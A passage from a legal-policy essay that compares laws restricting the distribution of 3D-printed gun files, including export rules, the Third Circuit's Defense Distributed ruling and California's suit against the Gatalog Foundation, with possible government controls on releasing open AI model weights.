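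Publishing weights would fit the idea of an export much better than Anthropic's service did, because a foreigner who downloads a model receives the whole technology. The Harvard Law Review essay accepts that giving someone access to weights is probably a release of technology, but doubts that answering their prompts is. Commerce's obstacle would be the exemption for published technology. One of the two provisions it cited against Anthropic applies only to items "subject to the EAR" (Commerce's export regulations), and published software is not. No court has settled what would happen if Commerce sent such a letter before an open release. The developer would argue that publication takes the weights outside the rules. Commerce would reply that the weights were still unpublished when the letter arrived, and that its other source of authority, a statutory power to impose interim controls on emerging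 technology, does not depend on the exemption.

Some US officials have also proposed restrictions on Chinese open models. Tech Policy Press reports suggestions of export controls in retaliation for Chinese companies' alleged use of American models' outputs to copy them. Lawfare reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called sanctions an option, and that more than 230 companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. Export controls are poorly suited to restricting Chinese models because the weights are coming into the country. At most, they could stop American sites from sending copies back out.

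### China's draft list

China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026. AsiaOne's report, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, says the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through a website or app. Like the American rules, the draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers.

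But an exemption for what is already public may not cover new releases. The draft offers simplified licensing for open-source exports, which suggests that a Chinese company might need permission to publish a new model in one of the 23 categories. If so, the draft is closer to the State Department's old reading of ITAR than to Commerce's rule, under which publishing something is enough to exempt it. China's commerce ministry says most AI technology would remain freely exportable, and the final list may differ. Because the leading open model is Chinese, how China applies this clause could affect the supply of open weights more than any current American rule does.

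### A rule like section 734.7(c) for weights

Commerce could control open-weight releases the way it controls gun files, by adding a clause keeping certain weights subject to the export rules even after publication. Posting them would then require a licence. A developer could not easily avoid this by serving only Americans, because it would have to check the nationality of everyone who downloaded the model and stop them from passing it on. Just Security, a national-security law site, warns that such checks would destroy "the core of open access". In practice, the government would have a veto over open releases by American companies.

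Commerce would first have to decide which weights to cover. The gun rule separates machine-ready files from ordinary information, but that test would not exclude any AI weights, since all of them are ready for a computer to run. The gun rule also names the object that the file produces, which would not work for a model because it has no single product. Commerce could use the amount of computing used in training, as the Diffusion Rule did, or it could test what a model can do. Training compute is easier to measure but is a weaker indicator of danger, and relying on it may miss a small model with strong hacking skills. Testing capabilities would require officials or outside testers to examine each model before release.

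Delay would matter more for open-weight models than it did for gun files. The State Department spent nearly two years on its decision about the Liberator, and the design was just as useful afterward. Open models trail closed ones by roughly three to seven months, so a two-year review would amount to a ban for most commercial purposes. A much shorter review might still be worthwhile, because it would give a developer time to fix problems that testers found and give network defenders some warning. The First Amendment protections that Vagle wants in any licensing scheme could sensibly include the time limits and prompt court review that Jones found missing from ITAR.

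Such a rule would let the government punish an American who posted a controlled model, and it could make large American hosting sites remove their copies. But it could not undo earlier releases, because copies would remain on private computers and foreign servers, as the Liberator files did on The Pirate Bay. Anyone abroad could keep altering those models, and fine-tuning might give an older one new abilities.

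The United States also could not easily control new models from abroad. American export law mainly covers things that are in the United States or derive from American technology. If the United States delayed only American releases, users could turn to Chinese models, which are currently the strongest open ones. The rule would have more effect if China also restricted its companies, or if American open models became stronger than Chinese ones.

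Export law is also poorly suited to stopping crime at home. Davis wrote that if Defense Distributed could have limited its files to US citizens, "there is no question that it would be legal". Requiring a licence for foreign downloads might keep a model off the public internet, making it harder for American criminals to get, but that would be a side effect. An American criminal who got the model from another American would not have broken the export rules.

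## Whether gun files and model weights are protected speech

The Fifth Circuit left the State Department's licensing rule in force in 2016 without deciding whether Defense Distributed's files were speech. Ten years later, the company's challenge to a New Jersey law reached the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware. The law makes it a crime to give unlicensed people files that can program a 3D printer to make a gun. On 12 February, Judge Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, explained for a unanimous court how judges should decide whether the First Amendment applies to computer code, but the court did not decide whether it applies to gun files.

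### Coverage, protection and scrutiny

A court decides whether the First Amendment covers an activity before deciding whether it protects that activity. The amendment covers burning a flag in protest, for example, but not dropping one into a fire by accident. If an activity isn't covered, the free-speech challenge fails, and the government usually needs only a rational reason for its law. The government can still win even if the activity is covered.

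The outcome then depends heavily on how closely the judge examines the law, because laws rarely survive strict scrutiny but often survive intermediate scrutiny. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) illustrates the difference with two hypothetical laws. If a state banned pictures of cannabis in public service announcements, it would be restricting speech because of its content. A court would apply strict scrutiny and uphold the ban only if it was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. If a state banned all televised announcements after 10 p.m., the ban would apply regardless of topic, so a court would apply intermediate scrutiny. The state would then have to show that the ban substantially served an important interest and left people other reasonable ways to communicate, but not that it was the least restrictive option.

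### Bernstein, Junger and Corley

Around the turn of the century, three appeals courts considered whether code is speech. They distinguished source code, the text of a program in a language people can read, from object code, the machine language a computer needs to run the program. Software called a compiler translates source code into object code.

In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. Export rules required him to get the State Department's permission before publishing it. According to *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024), the department refused permission for both the source code and his academic paper about it. A trial judge ruled for Bernstein and suggested that even object code was a protected language.

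A divided Ninth Circuit panel also ruled for Bernstein in 1999, on narrower grounds. It held that encryption source code was expressive as cryptographers used it, because they relied on it to state hypotheses precisely and let colleagues check their work. It gave no opinion on object code, since the evidence did not show anyone using it expressively. The dissenting judge considered source code a building tool whose ultimate purpose was to encrypt messages. The full Ninth Circuit then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion. The government settled before the rehearing and let Bernstein post his work, so *Bernstein* has no legal force, though other courts often cite it.

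The Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, went further in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). A professor wanted to post encryption source code online to show how computers work. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. It compared source code to a musical score, which musicians can read but most people cannot. The court considered what the code could do only when choosing the level of scrutiny, and it chose intermediate scrutiny. It sent the case back to the trial judge without deciding whether the export rules were valid.

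In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the defendant had posted source and object code for a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs, despite a federal copyright law against distributing such programs. The Second Circuit distinguished code by whom or what the programmer was addressing. Instructions to a computer are never protected. A message to the program's user may be, depending partly on whether it engages the user's mind. Code that one programmer shares with another is speech, even object code, since some programmers can understand it. The court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law, which it said targeted the code's ability to unlock DVDs and not anything the code expressed.

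Supporters of open software often sum up these cases as "code is speech". Rozenshtein argues that *Bernstein* supports only the claim that something can be speech even though it is code. None of the three cases produced a still-standing appeals ruling that strikes down a restriction on code. But *Junger* and *Corley* did require the government to justify its restrictions, which it would not have to do if the First Amendment did not cover the code.

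### The Third Circuit's test

In July 2018, New Jersey's attorney general ordered Defense Distributed to stop publishing gun files for the state's residents. The company took the files off its website and for a few months mailed them to customers on USB drives. The legislature passed its criminal law that November. The company has published the files online again since 2020, but it screens visitors and refuses the files to unlicensed people in New Jersey.

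Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation sued, arguing that all computer code is protected expression. A New Jersey trial judge dismissed the suit in 2023 and invited them to add more detail about the files. They declined and appealed.

Krause agreed with the older cases that the First Amendment can cover code, but she held that courts cannot assume it does, because code is "inherently functional". Anyone who invokes the First Amendment must show that the law burdens a use of the code that involves communicating ideas. The First Amendment does not cover "purely functional code with no expressive purpose, use, or intent".

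Krause rejected *Junger*'s comparison of code to music. A musical score has no purely functional use, she wrote, whereas code can make a machine carry out a task that expresses nothing. She also borrowed an argument from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who had criticised *Junger* when it was new. Robbing a bank is a very good way to teach someone how to do it, but that does not make robbery speech. If every act that conveys information about itself counted as speech, the First Amendment would apply to everything. She added that a law against distributing ransomware does not automatically violate programmers' freedom of expression.

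The plaintiffs also argued that their files were information, and that the Supreme Court had said in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) that creating and sharing information is speech. Krause replied that this remark was not necessary to the decision in *Sorrell*, where the state had tried to suppress marketing it disliked. She thought code was more like aeronautical charts, which convey information but which courts have treated as technical tools, closer to a compass than to a book. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the chart cases she relied on concerned liability for defective products, and a government ban on publishing charts would raise a different issue.

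Under Krause's test, judges consider the code's technical nature, including whether it is source code or object code, and how people use it in context. They also consider who is communicating with whom, what the code is for, and what it communicates, if anything. Krause did not say how much each factor counts or how a court should treat code that is partly functional and partly expressive.

### Why the plaintiffs lost

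The complaint did not show which files the New Jersey law restricts. Defense Distributed used "digital firearms information" for everything from design files to plain-text notes about federal gun laws, but the state law covers only files that can program a 3D printer to make a gun or gun part. Krause wrote that the judges could not tell whether the complaint's "files concerning" the Liberator were about the pistol's history, which anyone in New Jersey may publish.

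The plaintiffs also did not explain in their complaint what the restricted files express. They asserted that every file had technical, scientific, artistic and political value "in the abstract", which the judges treated as a bare conclusion. They listed several file formats without saying which were CAD files (which describe a design) and which were CAM files (which are ready for a printer). Krause acknowledged that CAD and CAM files may not fit neatly into the distinction between source and object code, but she declined to consider their properties because the plaintiffs had not explained them.

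Some accounts overstate the ruling. AmmoLand's *Third Circuit Rules 3D-Printed Gun Files Are Not Protected Speech* (2026) presents it as a decision about the files, when the company lost because it had not pleaded enough facts. Everytown Law, whose sister organisation supported New Jersey in the case, also overstates the result in *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution*. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) more accurately reports that code could be protected but that the company had supplied too few facts.

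In the Second Amendment Foundation's *SAF Files Petition for Rehearing in New Jersey 3D Printing Lawsuit* (2026), the losing side attributed the dismissal to legal technicalities. That is partly fair, since the judges never weighed New Jersey's reasons for the law, but the plaintiffs had turned down a chance to fix their complaint. They cannot bring the same claims again, though another publisher could file a more detailed complaint. New Jersey can keep enforcing its law in the meantime.

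### The petition to the Supreme Court

The Third Circuit refused on 10 April to rehear the case (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won’t revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). On 10 August, the plaintiffs asked the US Supreme Court to review it. New Jersey at first waived its right to respond, but the Court requested a response in September, and the state filed its opposition on 25 November. The docket (*Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport*, 2026, No. 26-184) showed no later order as of 2 December. The Court's request suggests that at least one justice was interested in the petition, but the Court rejects most petitions even after asking for a response.

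In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, the plaintiffs' lawyers, Blackman and Flores (2026), say the Third Circuit has created a split between appeals courts. Under *Junger*, the First Amendment covers code that communicates, and a court then considers the code's function when deciding how much regulation to allow. Under Krause's test, function can keep the First Amendment from applying at all. They argue that publishers of unfamiliar technology will now need expert-level detail in their complaints before they can gather evidence. They also point out that the Supreme Court has refused to exclude new media such as films, the internet and video games from the First Amendment.

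Krause expressly rejected *Junger*'s reasoning, so her opinion does conflict with it. The petition's claim of a broader consensus against her is weaker. It cites *Corley*, but the court in that case held that instructions to a computer are never protected, so it also limited First Amendment coverage based on what code does. The petition also cites a 2022 decision by the appeals court in Washington, D.C., but the government had conceded in that case that the First Amendment applied.

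The case may also be a poor one for settling the question about code. *Junger*'s rule would not help plaintiffs who had failed to show that the law restricts their files. Their best reply is that the New Jersey law explicitly names computer-aided design files, and that the complaint said they distribute such files. The petition also raises an unrelated dispute over which court should have heard the case. The Fifth Circuit ruled in 2022 that a Texas judge should not have transferred it to New Jersey, and the New Jersey court refused to send it back. The Supreme Court could take the case to resolve that dispute without deciding the question about code.

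Other courts have started to use the test in the meantime. According to the petition, a federal judge in Florida called it persuasive on 27 February and refused temporary relief to plaintiffs whose filings lacked the necessary facts. CTRLPEW's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed in that case, names San Francisco's city attorney and California's attorney general as defendants. The Florida ruling does not bind other courts, but it suggests that an AI developer might lose early in a case for the same reason. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), a law-journal comment, calls the Third Circuit's decision "a new test and a new obstacle".

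### The test applied to model weights

No court has yet applied the Third Circuit's test to model weights. A developer would have to show that the First Amendment covers its release, so gaps in the evidence would count against the developer, as they did against Defense Distributed.

The technical nature of weights counts against First Amendment coverage. Rozenshtein compares the source code for a very small model with the model's weights. Someone with basic Python skills can follow the code, but even a skilled engineer cannot make sense of the weights by reading them, and a real model has billions of them. Weights also differ from object code, which begins as text that a programmer wrote. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* stresses that no human writes weights, because a training process produces them.

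A developer could answer that weights do nothing until other software loads them. Defense Distributed said the same of its files, calling them "mere information stores" that do not run by themselves, and Krause did not decide whether that matters. An unreadable format does not by itself rule out protection. Nobody can read the numbers in a music file, but a ban on sharing music files would plainly raise First Amendment issues because people hear the songs. The developer would have to show that weights give an audience something comparable.

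Most people who download weights run the model to do tasks, but some researchers examine the weights themselves to learn how a model stores facts or why its safeguards fail. The test concerns the particular use that a law burdens, so a university group sharing a small model for study could have a stronger claim than a company releasing a general-purpose product. The Ninth Circuit panel relied on evidence of how cryptographers used source code, and AI researchers could offer similar evidence about weights.

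Openly released weights reach both computers and other engineers. *Corley* gave no protection to code as instructions to a computer, which is how the weights work on the downloader's machine. It did treat even object code as speech between programmers, but the Second Circuit's reason was that some programmers can understand object code. Almost nobody can understand raw weights without running the model or analysing it by computer. The paper and source code that a developer publishes alongside the weights are much more clearly addressed to people.

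The main purpose of weights is to make a model work. A developer may also want to share knowledge or make a political point about openness, and Krause's wording allows for those purposes because she excluded only code with no expressive purpose, use or intent. A court might still reject a purpose that the developer asserts only after being sued, just as it might reject a claim by Kerr's bank robber that he meant to teach.

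The hardest part of the test to apply is deciding what weights communicate. They contain an enormous amount of information drawn from the training data, but not in a form people can read. A court that required a message from one person to another would probably find none, though one that followed the Supreme Court's remark in *Sorrell* about sharing information might find that the information in the weights is enough.

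Under the test, the First Amendment probably does not cover an ordinary commercial release of weights. A researcher with detailed evidence of scientific use could have a stronger claim, and *Junger*'s reasoning would help any developer more than Krause's.

### The arguments over weights

Rozenshtein reached a similar conclusion two years before the Third Circuit's test. He argues that code is speech only when its expressive role outweighs its functional one. He accepts that there is no clear line but thinks weights are clearly more functional than expressive. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, likewise call weights predominantly functional and regard sharing them as conduct. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train and run models, which engineers write and discuss, but not the weights. They say the Ninth Circuit found in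 *Bernstein* that the First Amendment does not protect object code, but the panel left that question open.

Mark and Scher draw an analogy to the plans of a skyscraper, which are partly structural and partly artistic, and they would protect only the artistic part. They acknowledge that critics may find the two parts harder to separate in a language model, because its function is to produce language.

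Some supporters of First Amendment coverage argue that weights are scientific data, like seismograph readings, which are also meaningless to the naked eye. The Center for Democracy and Technology, Mozilla and others warned NTIA in 2024 that export controls on weights could hinder scientific dialogue and might implicate the First Amendment. In its *Public Interest Comment* (2024), the Abundance Institute told NTIA that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict the publication and use of open models. Rozenshtein responds to the comparison with scientific data by arguing that people mainly use weights to make a computer do something, not as a description of the world. That is true of most downloads, but it does not settle whether a law is constitutional if it also stops scientists from sharing weights in order to study them.

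Another argument for protecting model weights is that they embody the developer's expressive choices. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that social-media companies exercise editorial judgment when they select and arrange users' posts. In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the technology policy group TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) argues that AI companies make similar expressive choices when they pick training data, set a model's aims and design its safeguards. Blackman and Flores quote Justice Barrett's remark in *Moody* that an algorithm may "simply implement" people's expressive choices.

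This argument works better against some laws than others. A law that dictated which opinions a company's model may express would interfere directly with those choices, but a law that only barred the company from publishing its weights would not, since the company could still train the model as it liked and offer it online. A licensing scheme could fall in between if a company had to change its model's behaviour to get the licence. An article in Lawfare makes the related argument that AI "constitutions", the documents in which companies set out how their models should behave, contain protected expression. That is easier to accept because people write and read these documents, but protecting a document would not by itself protect the weights trained with it.

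Rozenshtein accepts that publishing weights could be a protest, for instance against AI regulation. The First Amendment would then apply, but the government could still enforce a restriction that served an important interest unrelated to the message and burdened expression no more than necessary. Protesters could also express their views in many other ways.

### The outputs of a model

A model's outputs have a much better claim to be speech than its weights do, because the outputs are usually words or pictures that people can understand. The dispute is over whose speech the outputs would be.

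Barthold argues that Americans may encounter ideas whatever their source, human or not, because the Supreme Court has recognised a right to receive information. Mark and Scher cite the scholar Eugene Volokh's point that this right extends even to foreign propaganda. They think the First Amendment probably protects text that a person uses a model to produce, much as it protects other speech people make with tools, but not the model as a speaker with its own rights.

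Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025), in *Intentionally Unintentional*, disagree. They argue that a model has no intentions, so its outputs are not speech, and users cannot have a right to receive speech that does not exist. Salib (2024) also denies that outputs are protected speech, but thinks the First Amendment is still relevant, because the government can burden speech indirectly by regulating the tools people use to speak and listen, such as loudspeakers. Salib counts AI outputs among these tools, and courts review laws regulating them less strictly than laws that restrict speech directly.

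If a model's outputs are protected speech, that protection could indirectly help the publisher of its weights. Rozenshtein gives the example of a video game. Even if the object code on the disc is not speech, the government could not ban the game's sale on that basis, because players have a right to the game. A ban on weights might similarly violate the rights of people who want to use the model. He thinks this would seldom matter, because most people use models that run on a company's servers and never need the weights.

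That answer is convincing for someone who wants help with a tax return. It is less convincing for someone whose questions the large companies' models refuse to answer, or who cannot safely send private papers to a company. These users would need to show that no lawful service meets their needs. Their case would be stronger if the available closed models were more restrictive.

### The scrutiny a release law would face

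If a court found that the First Amendment covers weights, the level of scrutiny would depend on how the law selected models. A law that applied to every model trained with more than a set amount of computing would not single out any topic or opinion, so a court would probably treat it as content-neutral and apply intermediate scrutiny. Mark and Scher note that courts have accepted road safety and energy conservation as important interests, so preventing attacks on hospitals or power grids should easily qualify. *Corley* also shows that a law aimed at what code can do may survive this scrutiny.

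The government would have more trouble showing that its law served that interest. Training compute is only a rough guide to danger, and the strongest open models are Chinese and already available for download. A developer could argue that keeping a weaker American model off the internet would restrict speech without protecting anyone. That argument would be weaker if the American model had a dangerous ability that no other open model had.

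A law based on a model's answers would be more likely to be struck down. If it barred companies from releasing a model that explained how to make a biological weapon, a court might treat it as a content-based restriction and apply strict scrutiny. Paradis (2024) draws on *Moody* to argue for strict scrutiny of laws aimed at language models. A law based on whether a model could break into a computer network by itself would look more like a rule about conduct.

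Mark and Scher think a carefully written law could survive even strict scrutiny. They rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on helping designated terrorist groups, even as applied to people who wanted to teach those groups to settle conflicts peacefully. The Court did not require proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. But that ban covered help to groups the government had named, whereas a ban on open release would keep a model from everyone, including the vast majority who would use it lawfully. *Holder* therefore supports the government's interest better than it supports such a broad restriction.

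A licensing rule would also have to satisfy the law on prior restraint. Mark and Scher say it would need clear standards for officials and safeguards like those Judge Jones found missing from the State Department's arms export rules. Courts require less of a scheme that regulates only the time, place and manner of speech. A compute threshold might qualify as such a scheme, but a rule that let officials reject a model because of its answers probably would not.

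An outright order against publication would need much stronger evidence. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher read the decision as allowing such an order only if publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". In 1979, a Wisconsin judge found the danger great enough to bar a magazine called *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published much the same information, so no higher court reviewed the order. Mark and Scher expect that a scheme for classifying AI research would have to meet the same standard. A law to control weights would therefore be safer from legal challenge if it did not restrict research papers or training code.

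Mark and Scher also warn regulators about obstacles outside the First Amendment. Congress would probably need to pass a new statute before an agency could require licences, and ordinary rulemaking may be too slow for AI. These obstacles would remain even if a court decided that weights were not speech.

A suit for damages would be easier to reconcile with the First Amendment than a licensing rule, because nobody would need permission to publish. Krause wrote that the First Amendment does not absolutely protect manufacturers whose products cause damage because they run on defective code. Her remark was not necessary to the decision, and it concerned manufacturers, not people who give code away. If the weights were speech, a developer could still argue that the threat of enormous damages would deter people from publishing lawful models.

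## State laws against distributing gun files, and their effect

New Jersey and California both forbid giving gun files to unlicensed people in their states, even if the publisher is elsewhere. Federal export rules, by contrast, don't stop one American from giving a file to another. New Jersey treats distribution as a crime, while California relies mainly on civil lawsuits.

### New Jersey's criminal law

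New Jersey's attorney general first tried to stop Defense Distributed without a special statute. In his letter of July 2018, he claimed that publishing the files broke the state's public nuisance and negligence laws, two theories that cities had used against gun makers. The legislature gave prosecutors a firmer basis that November. They must now show that:

- the defendant distributed something, by the internet or any other means, to a person in New Jersey who was not registered or licensed there as a gun manufacturer;
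- it consisted of digital instructions, in the form of design files or other code stored and displayed as a digital model;
- the instructions "may be used to program a three-dimensional printer" to make a gun, receiver, magazine or other component.

The recipient doesn't have to print anything. A separate clause makes it a crime for an unlicensed person to print a gun or gun part.

Defense Distributed argued that the phrase "may be used" made the law unconstitutionally vague. A criminal law is too vague if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, or if it gives officials so little guidance that they can enforce it as they please. The company admitted that the law clearly covered some of its files, but said that a file one programmer can use may be useless to another.

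Krause rejected this argument in the opinion that set out the Third Circuit's test for code as speech. She pointed out that the law covers only digital models and similar instructions, which leaves out the vast majority of code. It also covers them only if they can program a printer to make a gun or gun part. Whether a file can do that is a question of fact that does not depend on a particular programmer's skill or on the file's other uses. Some cases will be close, but juries often decide technical questions, and prosecutors must prove their case beyond reasonable doubt. The Supreme Court has struck down laws as vague when guilt depended on a wholly subjective judgment, such as whether someone's conduct was annoying.

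The company lost on free speech because its complaint lacked detail. The vagueness ruling is more useful to other states that want to copy the statute's wording, because it is about the statute itself. The company's petition to the Supreme Court does not seem to challenge that ruling, since neither of the two questions Josh C describes in *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court* is about vagueness.

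Krause also upheld the dismissal of the plaintiffs' Second Amendment claim because they had not alleged that the law stopped any of them from printing a gun. Someone who wanted to print a gun but could not lawfully do so might still bring such a claim.

### California's civil law

California's first statute on gun files took effect in January 2024 and let the attorney general and city and county lawyers sue distributors. Amendments in force since 1 January 2026 cover more kinds of files and let injured people sue too, according to the California Department of Justice's summary, *New Laws Related to Ghost Guns, Firearm Manufacturing* (2025).

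Section 3273.61 of California's Civil Code, reproduced by FindLaw, applies to anyone who knowingly distributes "digital firearm manufacturing code" to a person in the state or causes someone else to do so. Distributors may still supply federally licensed gun makers, military personnel on duty, law enforcement agencies and forensic laboratories. The definition names CAD and CAM files and covers files for milling machines as well as printers. It also includes files for silencers, barrels, large magazines and devices that make a gun fire automatically. As in New Jersey's law, the test is whether the file "may be used to program" a machine.

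In California, government lawyers can seek up to $25,000 for each violation and a court order to stop the distribution. Injured people can claim damages, and the distributor is strictly liable if someone unlawfully made the gun with its file, even if the file was for only part of the gun. California is therefore harder on a person who gives away a gun file than most courts before 2005 were on companies that sold guns. PLCAA probably won't protect the distributor, since a file is not a gun or a component of one.

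The statute also makes it easier to sue the people who run websites. A court presumes that someone has broken the law if they own or help manage a site that offers the files to unlicensed Californians and that, as a whole, encourages visitors to share gun files or use them to make guns. The person can still try to rebut this presumption.

Since January 2026, it has also been unlawful in California to "aid, abet, promote, or facilitate" the unlawful manufacture of guns. Public.law's *Civil Code section 3273.625* shows that this second law covers people who act knowingly, willfully or recklessly, with the same $25,000 maximum penalty and the same right for injured people to sue. Printing any gun without a manufacturer's licence counts as unlawful manufacture. In the Mexico case, the Supreme Court held that a person is liable for aiding a federal crime only if they want it to succeed. California's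 law requires only recklessness, which roughly means ignoring a known serious risk, so a publisher who doesn't care what downloaders do with a file could be liable. A matching misdemeanour covers only people who act knowingly or willfully.

### The suit against the Gatalog Foundation

On 6 February 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, used both sections to sue a Florida group that publishes gun files. They filed the complaint, *People v. The Gatalog Foundation, Inc., et al*, in a San Francisco court. The defendants are the Gatalog Foundation, the company CTRLPew, and three men who help run the foundation: Alexander Holladay, Matthew Larosiere and John Elik.

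The group's two websites link to pages on Odysee, a video and file-sharing site, where anyone could download more than 150 designs for free. Most are for handguns and rifles, but the state also objects to designs for silencers, large magazines and devices that turn an ordinary gun into a machine gun. The download pages didn't check where visitors were or whether they had a licence. An analyst working for the attorney general downloaded the collection from California in June 2024 and twice more by January 2026. State investigators then followed the instructions for one design and made a functioning handgun in about a working day.

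The complaint alleges that the killer of Brian Thompson, the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, used a version of the same design in December 2024. Christensen (2025) reported that Defense Distributed, in court papers from a copyright dispute with the Gatalog, had also blamed the Gatalog's files for the killing. Both accusers were opposing the Gatalog in court, and a shared design does not prove where the killer got his copy.

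The state is asking for a court order to stop the distribution, penalties of $25,000 per violation under each section, smaller penalties under its unfair competition law, and the defendants' profits. Neither section specifies whether a violation is a file, a download or a day online, so the total could vary enormously. The state alleges in its complaint that the group earns money from merchandise, donations and commissions, and that Holladay and Larosiere also run a company that sells parts kits for the printed guns. In American Rifleman's *California is Going After Out-Of-State Home Gunsmiths*, Larosiere describes the Gatalog as hobbyists who found each other online.

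CTRLPew sued California officials within a week, as Bloomberg Government's *Bonta ‘Ghost Gun’ Blueprint Suit Draws First Amendment Challenge* (2026) reported. After a federal judge in Florida refused temporary relief, CTRLPew, Holladay and others filed an amended complaint on 1 May, in which they said much more about what the files express. They called the files "digital sculptures" that most people look at on a screen, and said that a user needs separate software to turn them into printer instructions. One of their examples is a model of a pistol frame decorated with hearts, a cartoon of Pennsylvania governor Josh Shapiro, and the words "Cereal Number 1", a pun on "serial number".

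That model clearly has a message, though the same joke would work as a picture. The point about separate software may help the defendants' free-speech argument, but it helps less against the statute, which explicitly covers design files.

The defendants also say they published the files from Florida, without targeting any state, and before parts of the California law existed. Larosiere argues that California is in effect trying to regulate the whole internet. The state answers that the group did target Californians, since it described one design as suitable for people there and sold stickers mocking California's gun laws. The timing objection is strongest for downloads before 2026, because the newer section was not yet in force, and weaker for files still available on 7 January, when the analyst made the last set of downloads.

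They might also argue that those downloads were lawful because the statute lets them supply law enforcement agencies. The state would reply that the pages were open to every Californian, one of the two facts that trigger the presumption against website managers.

California has asked the San Francisco court for a preliminary injunction. According to CTRLPEW, state lawyers said they might need internet service providers to help carry out such an order. The plaintiffs in the Florida suit are asking for an order protecting what they publish, read and build in Florida. They are not asking the judge to halt the California case.

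### How publishers responded

Under pressure from New Jersey, Defense Distributed replaced open downloads of its files with drives sent by mail, and later began screening recipients. It now sends the files by encrypted transfer and refuses to send them to people outside the United States or to unlicensed people in New Jersey.

Holladay went further, and says he has stopped publishing any new work about guns since California sued. A fellow plaintiff, a Florida man whose printed gun keeps breaking at the grip, says Holladay has designed a stronger version but won't release it. California's suit has therefore also stopped Holladay's new designs from reaching Florida, where the man says he made his gun lawfully.

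These responses show that a state can restrict access to a file through a publisher it can identify and threaten with penalties. An AI developer could similarly screen people who want to download its weights. But screening controls only the first transfer. A customer in Texas who passes a gun-file publisher's checks can send the file to a friend in New Jersey. That customer would be breaking New Jersey law, but prosecutors would first have to identify the sender.

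### Whether the laws worked

Passing California's ban on distributing gun files was not enough to persuade the Gatalog, one of the best-known publishers of such files, to block Californians. The ban had been in force for more than five months when the state's analyst first downloaded the group's collection, which then had over 200 files. By January 2026, the collection had over 240. The law may have had little effect because the state had not yet used it against the group.

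A court order against the Gatalog could stop updates and new designs, but people who already have the group's old files could keep sharing them. Copies of the Liberator's files survived the State Department's 2013 order, and later publishers have planned for copying. The Gatalog's developers test a design before its final release so that the files can "live forever" and a stranger who finds them can still build the gun.

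Police recoveries of ghost guns have increased greatly, but the totals don't show how much of the increase came from printing. They combine printed guns with guns that people built from kits, which used to be the usual method. California police reported recovering 26 ghost guns in 2015 and an average of more than 11,000 a year from 2021 to 2025, according to the California Attorney General. Nationally, annual recoveries of suspected ghost guns grew from 1,629 in 2017 to 27,490 in 2023. California's figures for 2024 and 2025 also include devices that convert guns to automatic fire, so they aren't directly comparable with earlier years.

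San Francisco police recovered about 40 guns with printed components between 2022 and 2025, compared with hundreds of ghost guns linked to crimes, so printed guns were apparently still a minority there. The count is inexact because a gun with one printed part may have other parts that came from a shop or a kit.

The complaint says printed guns have become more attractive since the Supreme Court upheld the federal rule on kits in 2025. That is plausible, because a buyer who can no longer get a kit without a background check may turn to a printer. Recoveries of printed guns could therefore rise even if a state's law on files had slowed the increase. Better police reporting could also raise the recorded figures, and cheaper printers could increase the number of printed guns.

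The federal rule is changing. In August 2026 a judge permanently barred the government from enforcing parts of it against Defense Distributed and members of the Second Amendment Foundation (TechSpot, *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally*, 2026). The same month, a federal appeals court threw out a challenge to the rule by California and the gun-control group Giffords (Stempel, *US appeals court throws out California, Giffords ‘ghost guns’ challenge*, 2026). If kits become easier to buy again, recoveries of printed guns might fall for reasons unrelated to files.

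A useful test would compare separate yearly counts of printed guns in New Jersey and in similar states without such a law, before and after November 2018. It would also need to record where the guns' makers got their files. Without that information, the recovery figures don't show whether either state's law prevented any shootings.

### Controls on printers and materials

States can regulate the equipment too. *AB 1089 (Gipson)*, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the 2023 bill, says the bill would also ban marketing printers and milling machines in a way that knowingly or recklessly leads people to make guns illegally. Since January 2026, sellers of machines designed or marketed for making guns have had to warn buyers about the law and check that they are at least 18. The rule doesn't cover ordinary printers sold for making toys and household parts, although they may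 be able to print the same guns.

In October 2026 San Diego County went further and sued Polymaker, which makes plastic filament for 3D printers. The county alleges that the company deliberately sold filament to Californians for building illegal weapons (Sharp 2026, *New California ghost gun lawsuit takes aim at company*). It will need good evidence that the company intended this, because the filament has many innocent uses.

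A state could instead require 3D printers to include a check that blocks gun parts. The check would have to recognise a part from its shape or from the printer's movements, and small parts would be especially hard to identify because many harmless objects look similar. Users could also avoid the check by altering a design or using an older printer. The equivalent for AI would be a check in the chips or data centres that run a model. It might work in a large commercial data centre, but it would not cover a small model on a home computer.

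### Writing a similar law for model weights

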